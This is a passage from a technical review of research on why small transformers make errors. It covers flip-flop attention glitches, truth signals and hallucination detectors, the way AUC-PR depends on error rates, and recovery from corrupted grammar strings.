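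Liu and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a one-layer model trained on sequences of length 500. When they tested it on sequences longer than 800 with only one or two writes, its attention was correct near the beginning but later moved to recent tokens that carried no information about the stored bit. The proof covers only one layer and one way of representing position, so it does not establish how many of the six-layer models' errors have this cause.

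### Which remedies remove the errors?

Liu and colleagues tried changing the data, the model's size and the training method. The methods included dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the model to zero during training, here half of the values in the token vectors. They also included attention sharpening, which adds a penalty when a head spreads its attention over many positions.

| Change | Effect on errors | Errors removed? |
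|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary, sparse and dense strings together | Largest reduction for a transformer | In 6 of 25 runs |
| 3 or 10 times more training on ordinary strings | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones | No |
| Changing the transformer's size | No consistent trend | No |
| Dropout on token vectors | About 100 times fewer on sparse strings | No |
| Attention sharpening | About 10 times fewer | No |
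| Position encodings that are not trained | Fewer on dense strings, no clear effect on sparse ones | No |
| Replacing the transformer with an LSTM | None found | In all 100 runs |

Training on rare strings worked best, but it made the test strings part of the training distribution, so it did not show that the models had improved on unfamiliar ones. Even then, 19 of the 25 runs made at least one error. The method also requires knowing in advance which rare patterns will matter. This is easy for a language with one adjustable ignore rate and much harder for ordinary text.

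Without rare strings in the training data, the best results came from tuning dropout, position encodings and attention sharpening together, but these models still made errors. Sharpening concentrated attention on single positions, but sometimes on the wrong ones. In one model, attention stayed on an early write after a later one had replaced it. Liu and colleagues suggest that early positions get too much weight because every later position can attend to them, so they come up more often in training.

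A model could also write out the stored bit after every instruction, so it never had to look far back. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier evidence that it works on long synthetic sequences. This method would not help when the model must retrieve something within a single step, before it has written anything down.

### Flip-flops in newer architectures

Later transformer designs have reduced the errors much further by changing how attention handles position. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) lets a model count only selected tokens when it measures distance. If it counts only writes, the latest write is always at position 1, however many ignores follow it. *TRA* (2025) reports that this method comes very close to solving the flip-flop test, and that its own method, threshold relative attention, reached 100% accuracy with every random seed tried. It describes this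 as the first known case of a transformer doing so.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) takes a different approach. In the widely used rotary position encoding (RoPE), the effect of position on an attention score depends only on the distance between two tokens. In PaTH, it also depends on the tokens between them. Each token t contributes a matrix

H_t = I − β_t w_t w_tᵀ

and the attention score multiplies together the matrices of all tokens after the earlier position, up to the current one. To see how this can help, suppose that all writes have the same key vector w, of length 1. If β is 1 at a write, its matrix removes the direction w, and every earlier write gets a score of 0. If β is close to 0 at an ignore, the matrix changes almost nothing. The latest write therefore keeps its high score at any distance.

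With one layer, two heads and a width of 64, the PaTH model had an error rate of 0.0001% on sparse strings and no errors on ordinary or dense ones. A RoPE model of the same size had error rates of 40.3% on sparse strings, 6.9% on ordinary ones and 0.01% on dense ones. Two other recent attention designs had error rates of 36–39% on sparse strings. Unlike the six-layer models, these small baselines fit the short-memory explanation, since they were close to guessing on sparse strings and almost perfect on dense ones. They also had not fully learned the training task, so the comparison shows that PaTH makes the task easier to learn, but not how it would affect a larger model's rare errors.

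Other designs reintroduce recurrence. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks in which a model tracks the values of several variables. In one tier, instructions repeatedly set variables to new values, so each variable behaves like a flip-flop with more than two possible values. The experimenters trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

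The transformers did well at the training lengths. Those with RoPE kept working up to about ten times the training length, while those without position encodings began to fail just beyond it. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, generalised perfectly on this tier, and hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and attention came close. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores a table of keys and values that it can edit at every token. A write instruction replaces the entry for its key and an ignore instruction leaves the table unchanged, so a single layer can implement a flip-flop at any length.

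The same paper summarises proofs that no standard transformer with fixed-precision numbers can do this for strings of every length, although the result depends on how the arithmetic is rounded. The two-layer solution above is consistent with this because its constant c has to grow with the length of the string.

Recurrence does not guarantee a perfect score either. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) trained very small Mamba-2 models, which are also recurrent, on strings of up to 50 tokens. The one-layer model answered every read correctly in 96.25% of strings of 51 to 100 tokens, and the two-layer model did so in 99.05%.

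Zhou then added an undo instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the bit before it. The two-layer model solved 98.55% of strings of the training length, but only 41.10% in a harder test of the same length, with 11 writes followed by 10 undos. Zhou concludes that the model had learned to flip the current bit at each undo, which gives the right answer after "write 1, write 0, undo" but the wrong one after "write 1, write 1, undo". Flipping cannot fully explain the result, though, because ten flips return the model to the last written bit. That would be the right answer about half the time if the written bits were random, and the model did worse. The test still shows that a model can handle overwriting well but fail to recover an earlier state.

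### Tests on larger language models

Liu and colleagues also translated the task into English and gave it to five pretrained models, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. A write became "Alice turns the light on" or "Alice turns the light off", and an ignore became "Bob eats a banana" or "Bob eats an apple". After one worked example, the model had to complete the sentence "The light is turned". The larger models did best, and those with around 10 billion parameters could do the task, but every model became less accurate as the sequences grew longer.

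This pattern resembles the failures of the small transformers, but the test cannot show that the cause is the same. The pretrained models had to infer the task from an example, and nobody knows how often similar sequences appeared in their training data. They could have inferred the wrong task, or the wording could have caused the errors.

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that attention glitches cause some closed-domain hallucinations in large language models. They did not test this, and they say that confirming or refuting it is far beyond the scope of their paper. Testing it would first require identifying which part of a large model performs a given retrieval and what the correct result should be. Both are much easier to identify in the flip-flop task, where the retrieval is the whole task and the right answer is a single bit.

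More recent models have much less trouble with simple overwriting, and the declining accuracy in the light-switch test does not describe current frontier models on this task. On the StateBench tier closest to flip-flops, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports about 90% accuracy for two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, in whichever of six text formats suited them best. Four proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also did well on this tier, but they fell to chance on harder tiers, where variables are incremented or swapped, once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Even on simple overwriting, good benchmark accuracy does not rule out rare glitches, which Liu and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of reads to measure.

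### When learned associations compete with the context

The bits in a flip-flop string are random, so a model cannot learn in training that one answer is generally more likely than the other. In ordinary language, a model can learn such a preference. After "Anna gives a book to", the next word is often "the", because "to the" is common in English. But if the context also mentions Bob, "Bob" may be the better answer. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) study this conflict with artificial sentences in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*.

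Their program picks a trigger word, such as "to", and an output word, such as "Bob", and writes a sentence that contains "to Bob" at least once. The sentence may also contain "to the", where "the" stands for a generic word that is the same in every sentence. It ends with the trigger, and the next word is "the" with probability α and "Bob" with probability 1 − α. A model can learn "the" as a fixed association, but it has to find "Bob" in the context because the output word changes from sentence to sentence.

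Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can reach the lowest possible loss on this task, and that a form of gradient descent achieves it. The attention layer learns to attend to words that follow earlier occurrences of the trigger, and the feed-forward layer learns to predict the generic word. Earlier experiments had found the same roles for the two layers.

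The calculation is simplest when α is 0, so that only attention is needed. If the pair "to Bob" occurs C times and the vocabulary has N words, the model gives "Bob" the probability

e^(Cλ) / (e^(Cλ) + N − 1)

where λ is the strength of the attention to words that follow the trigger. With 1,000 words and one occurrence, the probability is 50% when λ is about 6.9 and 99% when it is about 11.5. Training increases λ steadily, so the probability approaches 1. The model can also give the right answer for an output word that it never had to predict in training, because it copies whatever word follows the trigger.

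Even the best possible model gives the generic word "the" a probability of α, so with α at 20%, sampling at temperature 1 produces "the" a fifth of the time. At temperature 0, the model always answers "Bob" if α is below 50% and "the" if α is above 50%. A model can therefore output the generic word instead of the answer in its context even when its attention works correctly, because the association was right more often in training. Whether this counts as a hallucination depends on what the output is compared with, since "the" is a valid continuation in the training data but the wrong answer to a question about who received the book.

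The two tasks should produce different mistakes. When a learned association overrides the context, the model should give the same common wrong word each time. The model instead outputs whatever bit is there when its attention goes to the wrong write. Sharper attention might prevent the second mistake, but it would not change how often the association was right in training.

The proofs rely on strong simplifications. They assume that every word has its own independent direction in the model's vectors, which requires at least as many dimensions as words. They also use a simpler attention formula than standard transformers do. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang used the standard formula only in their experiments. In the case without generic words, they restrict the attention weights to a single adjustable strength for each trigger. They show that ordinary gradient descent on the full attention matrix can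 reach a different solution, so the result does not guarantee that a normally trained transformer will divide the work in the same way.

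## Can a small model represent that a statement is false?

Small transformers can learn an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones if falsehoods tend to occur together in their training text. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this in models with as few as one attention layer. Detecting a model's own false answers is harder. Hron and colleagues trained detectors on the outputs of their knowledge-graph models and concluded that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect, but much of this result may come from how they scored the detectors.

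### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that, in text generally, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If it is right, a model can better predict the rest of a page by tracking whether the statements so far were true.

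The evidence that false statements cluster together in real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled about 2.1% of events as certainly false. Among pairs of events from the same article, both were labelled false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were scattered at random. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign would count as a false event, so the clustering may have little to do with false claims.

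The hypothesis develops an idea from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), which proposed that models learn to imitate truthful and untruthful kinds of author. Its experiments used a four-layer transformer trained from scratch on arithmetic equations from several simulated authors. The data used by Ravfogel and colleagues has no authors or differences of style, so a model can recognise a falsehood only by comparing it with the facts it has memorised.

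Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. A true sequence might be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, the true-attribute rate, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are drawn at random, as in "France Rome Japan Lima". The main experiment uses 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a ρ of 0.99.

Suppose a model has memorised every capital and must predict the last token. If it ignores the France pair, it does best by giving Tokyo a probability of about 99% every time. If it uses the pair, it can give Tokyo almost 100% after "France Paris" and spread its probability evenly over all 512 attributes after "France Rome". The table compares the losses in nats.

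| Prediction of the last token | Loss on true sequences | Loss on false sequences | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the France pair | 0.010 | 10.8 | 0.118 |
| Uses the France pair | 0 | 6.2 | 0.062 |

Detecting the falsehood cuts the average loss almost in half, even though only 1% of sequences are false. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

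which is 0.056 nats when ρ is 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when ρ is 0.5.

The signal lowers the loss by making the model less likely to output Tokyo after a false statement about France, but it does not make the model more truthful. "True" here means only that the attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in the training data, so a misconception that appeared more often than the fact would count as true.

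### How a true pair cancels out

To find out how a model could compute this signal, Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a simplified one-layer model with 20 subjects and 20 attributes. Each token has its own direction, and attention is fixed so that each position averages all tokens so far. Training changes only the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes to that average.

After training, "France" contributes a vector that adds Paris and subtracts France, while "Paris" contributes one that adds France and subtracts Paris. If all these contributions are equally strong, the two vectors cancel. "Rome" instead adds Italy and subtracts Rome, so "France Rome" leaves four uncancelled terms. The combined vector is therefore longer for a false pair than for a true one. In general, its squared length is greater by

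2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂

where α₁ and β₁ are the strengths with which a subject subtracts itself and adds its attribute, and α₂ and β₂ are the strengths with which an attribute adds its subject and subtracts itself.

A linear truth direction is one along which true and false statements fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A difference in length alone does not provide one, because the uncancelled terms point in different directions for different pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false at the attribute in this model without layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales every vector to the same length. Each vector also contains a component that encodes its position and is the same in every sequence. Rescaling shrinks this component more when the rest of the vector is long. If all four strengths are 1, the rescaled component is about 0.71 after a true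 pair and 0.58 after a false one, so a threshold between the two values separates them.

Normalisation also changes the model's confidence in the next attribute. In "France Paris Japan", the Paris terms cancel and Tokyo has the highest score. The vector is short, so rescaling enlarges Tokyo's lead. In "France Rome Japan", nothing cancels the Paris term from France, so Paris and Tokyo tie for the highest score. The vector is also longer, so both scores are smaller after rescaling and the model spreads its probability more widely.

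### Memorisation comes first

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer model from scratch, including its attention and token vectors. Its published dimensions imply about 0.8 million parameters. Within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true sequences. It also gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 in false sequences, where the attribute that appeared was random.

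A linear probe could not separate true from false until the model had trained on about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million sequences. The change was abrupt, and at roughly the same time the model lowered its probability for the correct attribute in false sequences. The cancellation mechanism would require such a delay, because a model cannot detect a mismatch with a fact it has not yet stored.

The probes again worked on activations after normalisation but did no better than chance on those before it. The trained token vectors also helped separate true pairs from false ones. Along their main direction of variation, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute were nearly opposite, so their average was close to zero.

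A higher true-attribute rate delayed the signal, but it still emerged when only one sequence in 1,000 was false. When every sequence was true, it never emerged in the fully trained model. The simplified model developed it from true sequences alone because its attention was fixed on the whole sequence. When attention can change and there are no false sequences, the France pair provides no useful information about Japan's capital, so training moves attention to "Japan" alone.

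The pattern also held for English sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 5 or 9 layers, this time with feed-forward layers, on CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements paired with false versions. Memorisation again came before linear separation, which was nearly perfect by the end. But they trained each model on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not explain why one direction in large models seemed to separate true from false statements across many subjects, which is why truth directions attracted attention.

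### Checks in pretrained models

If the hypothesis is right, false statements in a prompt should make a correct continuation less likely. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, using sentences about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that only imitates patterns in its prompt would behave the same way.

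A similar effect may occur when the model itself makes the false claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that in pretrained Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too. The increase was 1.08-fold in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71-fold in the 8-billion-parameter model. The analysis covered only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the influence of hard topics, but some parts of an answer may still be harder than others. The paper is a single-author preprint.

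Ravfogel and colleagues also changed Llama 3's activations along the line between the average vectors for true and false sentences. Moving them towards the true average tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. In contrast, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along a direction found by a hallucination probe and corrected none of their false outputs. The two results measure different things, since the correct answer can become more probable without becoming the model's top choice.

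Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to see when the signal appears in ordinary pretraining. They placed four true or four false statements before a final one. The probe's score here is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example from one class above a random example from the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The entropy gap measures how much less certain the model's final prediction was after false statements than after true ones.

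| Training step | Final facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases overlap much more than in the small models. The truth signal improves while the model is still memorising facts, perhaps because it keeps encountering new ones. In Pythia, the signal builds up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates it. The small model therefore shows one possible mechanism, and large models probably use others.

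Truth directions in large models also have limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe's accuracy could drop to chance on statements that required counting over a list of more than two items, even within a familiar subject. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models and cautioned that its probes might measure something other than truth.

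*Detection Without Correction* reports no hallucination signal in the activations of models below 400 million parameters. Far smaller models in the synthetic experiments did form a truth signal, so small size alone does not prevent one. However, their training data directly rewarded the signal, and their probes classified statements already in the input rather than the model's own answers.

### Detectors for the knowledge graph

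Hron and colleagues studied a model's own answers. They had each knowledge-graph model answer every training question five times at a sampling temperature of 1, then trained detectors to recognise the false answers. They compared two tasks:

- A sentence detector reads the finished triple, including the model's answer, and judges whether the answer is false.
- A token detector receives the model's internal vector for one token of the answer and predicts whether the answer has just gone wrong. If the right date is 2 October 1996 and the model writes 2 October 1997, the year is the first false token.

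Hron and colleagues built a head detector and a full detector for each task. A head detector adds a new output layer to the language model and leaves the other weights frozen, so it can use only information that is already easy to read from the model's activations. A full detector fine-tunes all the model's weights, so it can also learn new ways of processing the triple, and it does not have to preserve the model's other abilities. They therefore treat the full detector's score as a rough upper limit on how well the model could learn to criticise its own answers or decline to give them.

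Full detectors did better than head detectors, so a new output layer alone could not extract everything useful for detection. Across tasks, token detectors usually had higher accuracy, but sentence detectors had a clearly higher area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. The curve shows precision at each level of recall, and a perfect detector has an area of 1.

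The token detectors were at a disadvantage because they used vectors from the top layer, whereas head detectors attached to the best layer scored a few per cent higher. In preliminary tests, detectors that judged the question before the model had answered were less accurate than those that also read the answer.

As the language models grew, detection accuracy tended to rise while AUC-PR fell. Hron and colleagues relied on AUC-PR rather than accuracy because larger models make fewer errors, which makes even a detector that flags nothing more accurate. If only 5% of answers are false, such a detector is 95% accurate. From the AUC-PR results, they concluded that hallucinations are harder to detect in larger, longer-trained models.

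### Why AUC-PR can mislead too

AUC-PR also depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector always flags 80% of false answers and 10% of correct ones, whichever model it is judging. Its ability to separate them never changes, but its scores do:

| Hallucination rate | Accuracy if it flags nothing | Accuracy of the detector | Precision of the detector | AUC-PR of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
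| 50% | 50% | 85% | 89% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 88% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 95% | 89.5% | 30% | 0.05 |

Accuracy rises and precision falls, the pattern Hron and colleagues observed. Precision falls in the same way at every threshold, so AUC-PR falls too. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation measures, states that a random classifier's average precision equals the share of positive cases. The last column follows from this result.

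McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the general relationship. If π is the hallucination rate, then

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − π) · E[F(t)/A(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of correct answers that score above a threshold t, A(t) is the share of all answers that do, and E averages over the scores of the false answers. The hallucination rate appears only in the formula for AUC-PR, both directly and through A(t).

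Hron and colleagues incorrectly state that AUC-PR does not depend on the hallucination rate. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that the imbalance between true and false answers strongly affected their detectors. The imbalance also affected training because, with the same number of answers, a detector for a model that is wrong 5% of the time trains on a tenth as many false answers as one for a model that is wrong half the time.

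Their existing data could show how much of the trend remains without this effect. For a known hallucination rate π, each point on a precision-recall curve gives the share of correct answers that the detector wrongly flags:

F = R · π(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

where R is recall and P is precision. Plotting R against F gives the curve whose area is the AUROC, which could then be compared across model sizes.

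In pretrained models, larger size does not consistently make errors harder to detect. *Grad Detect* (2026), which detects errors from a model's gradients, found that detection accuracy and AUC rose with size within every model family. It told correct from incorrect answers with 71–75% accuracy for models with about 1 billion parameters and 74–78% for those with 7 to 12 billion. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) found similar AUC-PR scores for three sizes of Phi-3. These scores also need to be compared with chance. On one set of questions, the detector's AUC-PR was 0.69 for the smallest model, but 65% of that model's answers were false, so random guessing would have scored 0.65.

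### Do the two results conflict?

The results are compatible because one concerns whether a truth signal can exist and the other concerns how useful a detector is. Ravfogel and colleagues train and test their probes on equal numbers of true and false sequences, so the rarity of falsehoods does not lower the probe's score. Because they control the data and the architecture, they can show which conditions are enough to produce a signal. Hron and colleagues test detectors at each model's actual error rate. Their results show that users of a larger model would have to accept more false alarms for each error caught, but they do not show that the model's internal signal is weaker.

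The difference in training data also matters. A context window in the knowledge-graph experiments holds about 20 triples, all of which count as true. This resembles the synthetic setting where every sequence was true, in which the fully trained model developed no truth signal. A truth signal may therefore not have been useful to the knowledge-graph models during training, whatever their size. Training them with some windows of false triples would test this.

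The cancellation mechanism compares an attribute in the text with the one in memory, so it could catch a random attribute inserted by an experimenter or an unlikely answer sampled at a high temperature. It would miss an error when the model outputs a wrong attribute it has stored, because the text and the memory would match.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar weakness in pretrained models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together, although he was born in Honolulu. To identify such errors, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. They called a false answer "associated" if blocking changed the prediction more than it did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

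Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors on equal numbers of correct and false answers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones. Using the answer's probability to detect associated errors gave an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. The way associated errors were selected makes some similarity to correct answers inevitable, but corrupting the subject's internal vectors also affected both groups in much the same way. They conclude that these activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true.

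Rarity cannot explain this difference, because the test sets were balanced. If larger models mostly eliminate unassociated errors, their remaining errors could be harder to detect. Hron and colleagues did not classify errors this way, so their data cannot show whether this happened in the knowledge-graph models.

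## Can a model trained on a formal grammar recover from corrupted input?

A transformer trained only on error-free strings from a formal grammar usually fails to continue a string correctly when some of its opening symbols are wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li found that these transformers do much better if some of their training strings contain errors, but only at a low sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, they continue a corrupted string with more errors.

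### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar has terminal symbols, which appear in the finished string, and nonterminal symbols, which stand for larger units. Its rules replace a nonterminal with a sequence of other symbols, whatever surrounds it. One nonterminal is the start symbol. Here is a small grammar with the terminals 1 and 2 and the start symbol S:

- S → A B, or S → B A
- A → 1 2, or A → 2 1 1
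- B → 1 1, or B → 2 2 1

To derive a string, we begin with S and apply rules until only terminals remain:

S ⇒ B A ⇒ 2 2 1 A ⇒ 2 2 1 1 2

These steps form a tree, with S at the root, B and A below it, and the digits as leaves. The tree is hidden because the finished string contains only the digits.

The grammar generates eight strings. The string 1212 is not among them because it consists of two A units, which no rule allows. But both of its three-symbol runs, 121 and 212, occur in the valid string 221211, so a model that checked only whether each run of three symbols can occur in a valid string would accept 1212.

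A program can check validity exactly with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. The program works from the shortest stretches of the string to the longest, recording which nonterminals could have produced each one. In 22112, the first three symbols can form a B and the last two an A, so the rule S → B A covers the whole string. The middle three symbols, 211, can also form an A, but no parse of the whole string uses it because it leaves a single 2 on each side. Algorithms from the 1960s do this in time proportional to the cube of the string's length (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026, *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*). An experimenter can therefore score any continuation a model writes, even when the grammar allows an enormous number of valid ones.

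### Making the grammar hard to guess

Ordinary English syntax is too easy for testing whether a model can recover from corrupted input. Allen-Zhu and Li derived a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. Its strings average only 28 symbols, and the unit that two neighbouring symbols belong to is often clear from those symbols alone. After a transformer with 135,000 parameters was trained on this grammar, about 95% of the strings it generated were valid.

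Their main synthetic grammars have seven levels, with the start symbol at the top and three symbols at each level below it. Each nonterminal has two to four rules, and each rule produces two or three symbols of the next level. Strings can be up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols long, with a median length between 238 and 307, depending on the grammar. Having so few symbols makes the strings locally ambiguous, since the same short run can come from different nonterminals or straddle two units, as 211 does in the example above. Grammars with more symbols per level were much easier to learn.

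Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style transformers with 86 million parameters from scratch on 4.9 billion symbols. They generated new strings throughout training, so the models could not succeed by memorising them. Given the first 50 symbols of a valid string, the models usually completed it correctly. Probes on the last layer could also identify almost perfectly which nonterminals (the grammar's larger units) each symbol belonged to, although the training data never included the nonterminals.

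A valid continuation depends on which units are complete, not on the exact symbols inside them. In the small grammar, 11 and 221 each form a B, which must be followed by an A. A model that identifies the B despite a wrong symbol can still continue correctly.

### Corrupted openings

To test recovery, Allen-Zhu and Li took the first 50 symbols of a new valid string and gave each a 15% chance of being replaced by a random terminal. This selects 7.5 positions on average, of which about five change if the random draw can return the original symbol.

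The model receives the corrupted opening and generates the rest of the string. The scorer then puts the original opening before the model's continuation and checks whether the whole string is valid, so the continuation has to fit symbols that the model never received.

A perfect score may therefore be impossible. Suppose corruption changes the opening 221 to 211 in the small grammar. Nothing in 211 indicates an error, so a model could reasonably treat it as an A and add 11, which gives a valid string. But the scorer adds that 11 to the original opening and checks 22111, which consists of two B units and is invalid. A 50-symbol opening contains far more evidence about the original units, but some corrupted openings may still be ambiguous.

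Models trained on clean strings produced valid results about 30% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then corrupted some or all of the training strings in one of three ways. The table gives the approximate accuracy on corrupted openings at low temperatures (0.1 or 0.2).

| Errors in the training strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Each terminal has a 15% chance of replacement by a random terminal | 79% |
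| Each nonterminal one level above the terminals has a 10% chance of replacement by a random one | 82% |
| Each nonterminal one level above the terminals has a 5% chance of turning into a fixed other one | 60% |

Only the first kind of training error matches the errors in the test. The second kind replaces whole units with other well-formed units, and it helped about as much as the first, so a model does not need to train on exactly the errors it will encounter. The third kind helped less, but it was both rarer and more predictable than the second, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so the gap between 79% and 82% is too small to interpret.

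At low temperatures, accuracy was similarly high whether a tenth or all of the training strings had errors. With the first kind of error, the chance that a 250-symbol string contains no changed symbol is 0.9²⁵⁰, or about 4 in a trillion. A model trained only on such strings therefore had practically no correct examples, yet most of its continuations obeyed the grammar.

A model can recover from corrupted input because the program builds a valid tree before changing some of the leaves, so later symbols still mostly follow the original structure. A model that works out the units from imperfect evidence will predict those symbols better. Models trained on clean strings never had to learn this skill, which probably explains why they did so badly.

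### The mode switch

At a temperature of 1, models trained on a mixture of clean and corrupted strings behaved differently depending on the opening:

- After a correct opening, they mostly wrote a correct continuation.
- After a corrupted opening, they always made further mistakes.
- With no opening, they wrote flawed strings about as often as flawed strings occurred in training.

Allen-Zhu and Li call this a mode switch, and a model needs it to predict the training data accurately. Suppose 10% of the training strings are corrupted, with errors of the first kind. Clean strings never break a rule, so a single violation proves that the current string is corrupted, which makes more errors likely. If the first 50 symbols are valid, the probability that the string is corrupted falls from 10% to about 0.06%, because only about 0.5% of corrupted strings get that far without a change. This estimate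 ignores changes that happen to leave the opening valid.

The switch depends on errors clustering in particular strings. If the experimenters had spread the same number of errors evenly over all the strings, one error would not have made another more likely, and having two modes would not have helped the models predict the text. The truth signal that Ravfogel and colleagues studied depends on clustering in the same way.

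A low temperature suppresses the mistakes without returning the model to its clean mode. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a position in a corrupted string where the grammar allows only one symbol, an ideal model that has identified the tree gives the right symbol a 90% probability and each of the two wrong ones 5%. At a temperature of 1, the chance of generating 200 such symbols without an error is less than one in a billion. At 0.2, the chance of an error at each position falls to about one in a million, and 99.98% of 200-symbol continuations contain no errors.

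Lowering the temperature works only if the right symbol is more probable than any wrong one. Random errors satisfy this condition because each particular mistake is rare. If the training data contained the same mistake more often than the correct form, a lower temperature would make the model repeat the mistake more reliably. A low temperature also reduces the variety of outputs, as it did in the knowledge-graph experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that keeping a model in its correct mode at high temperatures may require further fine-tuning, which they did not test.

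### From inserted errors to a model's own errors

The mode switch suggests how one error could cause many more. A model sampled at temperature 1 will occasionally output a wrong symbol even in its clean mode. That symbol becomes part of its input and could switch the model into its flawed mode for the rest of the string.

Allen-Zhu and Li did not directly test whether a model can recover from its own errors, because they inserted all the errors before the model started writing. A model's own errors may be rarer than the inserted ones and may follow a different pattern. They mention that at high temperatures, pretrained models such as Llama and GPT-3 tend to respond to ungrammatical prompts with new grammatical mistakes. Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims were more common after an earlier unsupported claim, which could have a similar cause.

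The grammar results are weak evidence about whether a model can recover from false factual claims. In a long string from the grammar, the symbols around a wrong one help identify the unit it belongs to. In the synthetic biographies, a wrong birthplace breaks no rule and the person's other attributes don't help identify the right one, so the model can recover only if it has stored the fact.

### Separating reasoning from writing

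One proposed remedy is to stop a model's written output from affecting its later reasoning. *JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2026) divides the work between two networks. The Reasoner produces a whole sequence of internal vectors, each computed from the ones before it, and the Talker then turns them into tokens. The Reasoner never receives these tokens, so a badly chosen one cannot change the reasoning.

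They tested the design on a grammar modelled on Allen-Zhu and Li's, with five levels, three terminals and strings typically 600 to 700 symbols long. They trained a JEPA-Reasoner with 315 million parameters and an ordinary transformer with 338 million on its strings, then replaced up to 30% of the input symbols with wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on each of the next four symbols.

| Wrong input symbols | Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
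|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Transformer | 92.3% | 91.8% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| 0% | JEPA-Reasoner | 91.9% | 74.1% | 57.2% | 66.5% |
| 15% | Transformer | 75.4% | 62.7% | 45.1% | 52.7% |
| 15% | JEPA-Reasoner | 72.6% | 56.8% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| 30% | Transformer | 64.0% | 54.4% | 40.1% | 45.2% |
| 30% | JEPA-Reasoner | 60.6% | 49.2% | 42.0% | 48.7% |

Liu, Chen and Woodruff emphasise relative accuracy, which is each model's score as a share of its own score on clean input. By this measure, the JEPA-Reasoner generally does better than the ordinary transformer after the first symbol. In absolute terms, however, the transformer is more accurate on the first two symbols at every level of corruption. The JEPA-Reasoner is slightly more accurate only on the third and fourth symbols, once 10–15% of the input is wrong.

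Relative accuracy also exaggerates the difference between the models on the second symbol. Guessing among three terminals is right a third of the time, so no model's accuracy should fall much below 33%. With 30% of the input wrong, the JEPA-Reasoner keeps 66% of its accuracy and the transformer keeps 59%. If only accuracy above 33% counts, they keep 39% and 36% of it. The JEPA-Reasoner's advantage on the third and fourth symbols remains after this adjustment.

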